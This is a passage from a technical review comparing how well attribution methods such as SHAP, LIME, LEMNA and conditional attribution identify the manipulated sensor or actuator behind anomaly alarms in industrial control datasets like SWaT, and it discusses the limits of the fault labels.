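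When the alarm goes off, the operator does not know when the fault started. An engineer reviewing the stored data the next day can try several windows, however, and Fung and colleagues recommend this kind of use. It may even help with faults the detector missed. On the 53 manipulations the CNN did not detect, AvgRank was 0.334 for raw errors, 0.172 for SHAP and 0.106 for LEMNA, about the same as for the detected ones. Since there was no alarm, someone would still have to suspect that something had gone wrong at that time.

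### Large deviations, pumps and valves

Fung and colleagues found that, in windows that start with the manipulation, every method tended to rank the faulty part nearer the top when the manipulation was larger. The manipulations ranged from 0.06 to 91 standard deviations from the mean. The correlation between the logarithm of the size and the faulty part's rank was between −0.50 and −0.60 for SHAP, and between −0.34 and −0.45 for the deep detectors' raw errors. The methods therefore help least with small deviations, which an operator is also least likely to notice on a chart. They also do less well on deviations that build up gradually.

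The type of part mattered too. These are the AvgRanks for the CNN over all 156 manipulations.

| Manipulated part | Raw errors | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.085 |
| Actuator with a continuous setting | 0.306 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| Actuator with fixed states, such as on and off | 0.330 | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

SHAP was much better than raw errors at finding a manipulated continuous actuator, and slightly worse at finding a manipulated sensor. Every method had trouble with pumps and valves that only switch between fixed states, which Fung and colleagues attribute to treating these states as ordinary numbers. However, SWaT's pumps and valves have fixed states, while most of the continuous actuators belong to the simulated chemical process, so comparing the types also partly compares a real plant with a simulation.

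The same caution applies to comparing attacks on one part with attacks on several. LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN rose from 0.070 when one part was manipulated to 0.252 when several were, and SHAP's rose from 0.151 to 0.231. But all 89 simulated cases changed a single variable, and the attacks on several parts all come from the two water plants.

### Adding the rankings together

Raw errors do well on sensors and the attribution methods do well on continuous actuators, so Fung and colleagues combined them. They scaled the raw errors, the saliency map and LEMNA's attributions to a common range and added them. For actuators, they first multiplied the saliency map and LEMNA's attributions by a weight $\beta$.

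The combination had a lower AvgRank than any single method at most of the moments the researchers tested, both after the alarm and after the start of the manipulation. The best weights were between 1.5 and 3.25. With a weight of 2.5, the combination worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, so a short wait seems worthwhile when the plant allows it. The researchers found the best weight and waiting time on the same manipulations they used for scoring, which probably makes the result a little too favourable. The combination does not include SHAP, LIME or a replacement test.

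### What seven practitioners thought of imperfect lists

A list can be useful even if the first sensor on it is often wrong. Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems, mostly in security and engineering, to rate hypothetical lists for an attack on SWaT. The ratings run from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The percentages show how often the manipulated part would be missing from the list.

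| Sensors shown | High miss rate | Medium miss rate | Low miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 sensors in that version of the data, which always includes the one at fault, was rated 2.43. The high miss rates are roughly those of raw errors at the moment of the alarm for the LSTM on SWaT, and the medium ones are roughly those of the best combination of methods. By these ratings, current methods are between slightly and moderately useful.

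At a miss rate of 10%, the participants rated a list of five sensors at 4.14 and a list of 20 at 3.14. They may prefer a shorter list. They may also have rated each option against the others in the same question, since 10% was the lowest miss rate offered for five sensors but the middle one for 20. With seven participants and no real alarms, the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

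Three participants complained about false alarms that led to "wild goose chases", and two said operators would be unlikely to trust a model with a high error rate. One preferred a list of at most ten sensors with very few misses, though this depended on how much work it takes to check each sensor.

### SHAP, ShaTS and conditional attribution on the same detectors

Mishra and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP, ShaTS and their own conditional attribution method on the same SWaT detectors. Conditional attribution replaces the readings of one sensor at a time with readings from similar normal windows. The table gives their main results, which are for a variational autoencoder. The two conditional versions differ in how they search for similar windows.

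| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | CW@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.196 | at most 0.020 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 | 0.004 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 | 0.122 |
| Conditional, autoencoder search | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 | 0.245 |
| Conditional, UMAP search | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 | 0.243 |

Kernel SHAP did no better than guessing which sensor was at fault. ShaTS, which also computes Shapley values but treats each sensor as one player, found several times as many faulty sensors, so Shapley values themselves are not the problem. Kernel SHAP estimates values for thousands of separate readings, and the noise in those estimates may be enough to explain its failure.

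The averages are based on few attacks, and the paper gives individual results for 36. With the autoencoder search, conditional attribution put every manipulated part in the top three for 17 of them, some of the parts for five and none for 14. Counting the five partial successes as fractions, the total is equivalent to 19.3 attacks, compared with about 14 for ShaTS and two for Kernel SHAP. Conditional attribution's lead over ShaTS therefore amounts to about five attacks. In four attacks, it put the right part in the top three with the autoencoder search but not with the UMAP search.

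The methods ranked in nearly the same order on four other detectors, so the ranking is less likely to be due to chance. The figures are top-3 recall.

| Detector | Kernel SHAP | ShaTS | Conditional, autoencoder | Conditional, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.055 | 0.393 | 0.537 | 0.481 |
| Autoencoder | 0.097 | 0.332 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| LSTM | 0.041 | 0.407 | 0.490 | 0.462 |
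| Temporal convolutional network | 0.046 | 0.462 | 0.555 | 0.569 |
| Transformer | 0.092 | 0.475 | 0.564 | 0.518 |

However, the same attacks are used all five times, so the table can show whether the result depends on the detector, but not whether it would hold for new faults.

Mishra and colleagues also compared four methods designed for root-cause analysis, most of which look for causal links between variables. The best of them had a top-3 recall of 0.290, and two never put a manipulated part in the top three. The comparison does not include LIME, a counterfactual search or raw-error ranking. Without raw-error ranking, it is impossible to say how much of the 0.537 an operator could have achieved from the raw errors alone.

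Under the formula for the confidence-weighted score, an attack on two sensors can score at most 0.5, because the two shares add up to at most 1 and are then divided by two. But the published score for one attack on two chemical analysers is 0.688, so the program seems to have calculated something slightly different.

### Finding the sensor early and keeping it

An explanation that names the right sensor only briefly is hard to use, so Mishra and colleagues measured earliness and persistence during each attack. Earliness $E$ is 1 if a manipulated part is in the top $k$ from the start, and it falls towards 0 the longer this takes. Persistence $A$ is the share of the attack during which at least one manipulated part is in the top $k$. The combined score is their harmonic mean, $2EA/(E+A)$, which is high only if both are high.

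For the top three sensors, Kernel SHAP scored 0.064, ShaTS 0.422 and both versions of conditional attribution about 0.50. Guessing the same three sensors throughout an attack on one part would average 0.059. Guessing again at every step of a long attack would score about 0.11, because one of the guesses would soon be right by chance, which makes $E$ high.

Results for individual attacks depend heavily on the moment chosen. In attack 1, on the valve MV101, conditional attribution with the autoencoder search had a top-3 recall of 1 but a combined score over time of 0.10. In attack 36, its top-3 recall was 0 but its combined score over time was 0.72. A study that reported a single moment could count either attack as a success or a failure.

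### Ten variables and a blast furnace

Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison on MSDS, a data set from a distributed computing system. It has only ten variables, so the top ten always include the faulty one, and every method had a top-10 recall of 1.000. Guessing would give a top-3 recall of 0.300, and Kernel SHAP again did about the same, with 0.311. With so few variables, ShaTS already got 0.915, which left little room for improvement, and the conditional versions got 0.948 and 0.956.

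The researchers also tried conditional attribution on an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, together with the engineering company Paul Wurth. Process engineers confirmed that it identified the right groups of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they examined. The researchers also added spikes, drifts, dropouts and other artificial faults to single sensors, and report that the method found them consistently. The paper gives no recall for either test, and one of its authors works for the company, so the results suggest that engineers find the output plausible but don't measure its accuracy.

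### An aircraft engine and a ventilation unit

Sipple and Youssef asked technicians which measurements matter for diagnosing two real faults. One was a failing fuel pump on a small aircraft, with 16 measurements and 448 anomalous observations. The other was a broken temperature sensor in an office ventilation unit, with 12 measurements and 406 observations. Their detectors scored each observation separately rather than a window of observations.

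If the technicians chose $m$ measurements, each of those measurements got a label of $1/m$ and the others got 0. The attribution error is the average absolute difference between these labels and the attributions, so lower is better.

| | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | All attributions zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 6.25% |
| Ventilation unit | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 8.3% |

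Integrated gradients had significantly lower errors than SHAP and LIME on both faults, but only slightly lower errors than an explanation that assigns zero to everything. SHAP and LIME did worse than this empty explanation. Its error, shown in the last column, follows from the definition and is 1 divided by the number of measurements, because the labels add up to 1. LIME's error on the aircraft is above 12.5%, the highest value possible if attributions are positive and add up to at most 1, as the paper requires. Some of LIME's attributions must have broken that rule, which makes its result hard to interpret.

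The comparison also favours integrated gradients because Sipple and Youssef started its path from the normal observation closest to the anomaly. They describe the usual versions of SHAP as lacking such a contrasting normal case, so part of the gap may come from the replacement values. The 854 observations also come from only two faults.

### Near-random rankings on a storage cluster

The most discouraging result for raw scores comes from SHAD, the benchmark by Stanzione and colleagues. It contains 215 recordings of a cloud-storage cluster, each with 171 metrics logged once a minute for about 17 hours. In most recordings, the experimenters disconnected disks, cut off servers or killed storage processes.

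One study took three of the best detectors (a reconstruction model, a forecasting CNN and a clustering method) and ranked the metrics by the score each detector gave them. It graded the rankings with NDCG, which gives more credit to labelled metrics near the top. If only one metric is labelled, NDCG is 1 when that metric ranks first, 0.63 when it is second and 0.5 when it is third. All three detectors were good at detecting the failures, but their rankings scored almost the same as a random order.

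The results were worst for disk failures, which have between 4 and 12 labelled metrics on average, and best for simultaneous failures of storage processes, which have about 140. This difference is weak evidence about the detectors, because a random pick from the 171 metrics is right 82% of the time when 140 are labelled and 2% of the time when four are.

Stanzione and colleagues did not test SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals, so SHAD provides evidence only about the detectors' own scores. Those scores did much better in the tests by Fung and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that SHAD's labels leave out the metrics that a failure disturbs elsewhere in the cluster.

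### One method, three levels of accuracy

Three studies give a separate hit rate for SHAP on SWaT, ranging from chance level to about ten times chance. The first row of the table shows a range because the paper's total and its list of attacks differ by one. The figure for Avdalović and colleagues comes from their comparison with factorization machines.

| Study | Detector | SHAP's result | Chance |
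|---|---|---|---|
| Franco de la Peña and colleagues | Classifier trained on labelled attacks | First in 5 or 6 of 21 attacks (24–29%) | 2% |
| Avdalović and colleagues | LSTM forecaster | In top five for 21% | 10% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Variational autoencoder trained on normal data | In top three for 5.5% | 6% |

LIME's top-five result in the study by Avdalović and colleagues was 10%, which is also what guessing would give.

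The studies examined the same plant but differ in almost everything else. Franco de la Peña and colleagues used ten-step windows and counted only detected attacks, and their classifier had seen parts of some of the same attacks in training. They averaged each sensor's share over the whole attack, which smooths out noise that would distort a single ranking. They counted an attack on several parts as a success if any of those parts ranked first. Mishra and colleagues used 50-step windows and gave only partial credit for such attacks. Fung and colleagues split these attacks into separate manipulations and ranked the sensors at the first moment of detection.

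These choices can change a result more than the explanation method does. ShaTS ranked the right part first in about two-thirds of attacks (13 or 14 of 21) in its original test, but put it in the top three only 39% of the time in the comparison by Mishra and colleagues. It is therefore safe to rank the methods only within one study, on the same detector and the same attacks, and not by the best figure from each paper.

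### What a fault label marks

Some attacks are impossible to attribute correctly. Attack 4 on SWaT targets the valve MV504, which is not among the 51 recorded variables that Franco de la Peña and colleagues list, so no ranking of those variables can include it. They still count the attack as a failure, and Mishra and colleagues score it as zero.

More often, the label is correct but narrow. It marks only the part that the attacker manipulated, so an explanation gets no credit for naming a pump that a false tank level disturbed. A method can also get full credit for naming the manipulated sensor even if the detector's score hardly depended on it.

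The technicians who helped Sipple and Youssef chose the measurements relevant to the diagnosis, and these can include symptoms. In the ventilation unit, the broken temperature sensor also caused too much airflow and kept a hot-water valve open. An explanation that pointed to the airflow could be correct by the technicians' standard but not by SWaT's.

Labels can also separate a cause from its effects in time. In *Exathlon*, Jacob, Song and colleagues (2020) recorded 2,283 metrics every second while data-processing jobs ran on a four-machine cluster. They caused 97 anomalies of six types, such as bursts of input, competition for processor time and crashed processes. For each anomaly, they marked when the cause was active and how long its effects continued afterwards. A researcher could use these labels to check whether an explanation points to the period of the cause or only to the aftermath,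 which is difficult with the SWaT labels. But the labels give the time and type of each anomaly, not the metrics responsible, so a researcher would have to decide which of the 2,283 metrics count as correct before calculating top-$k$ recall.
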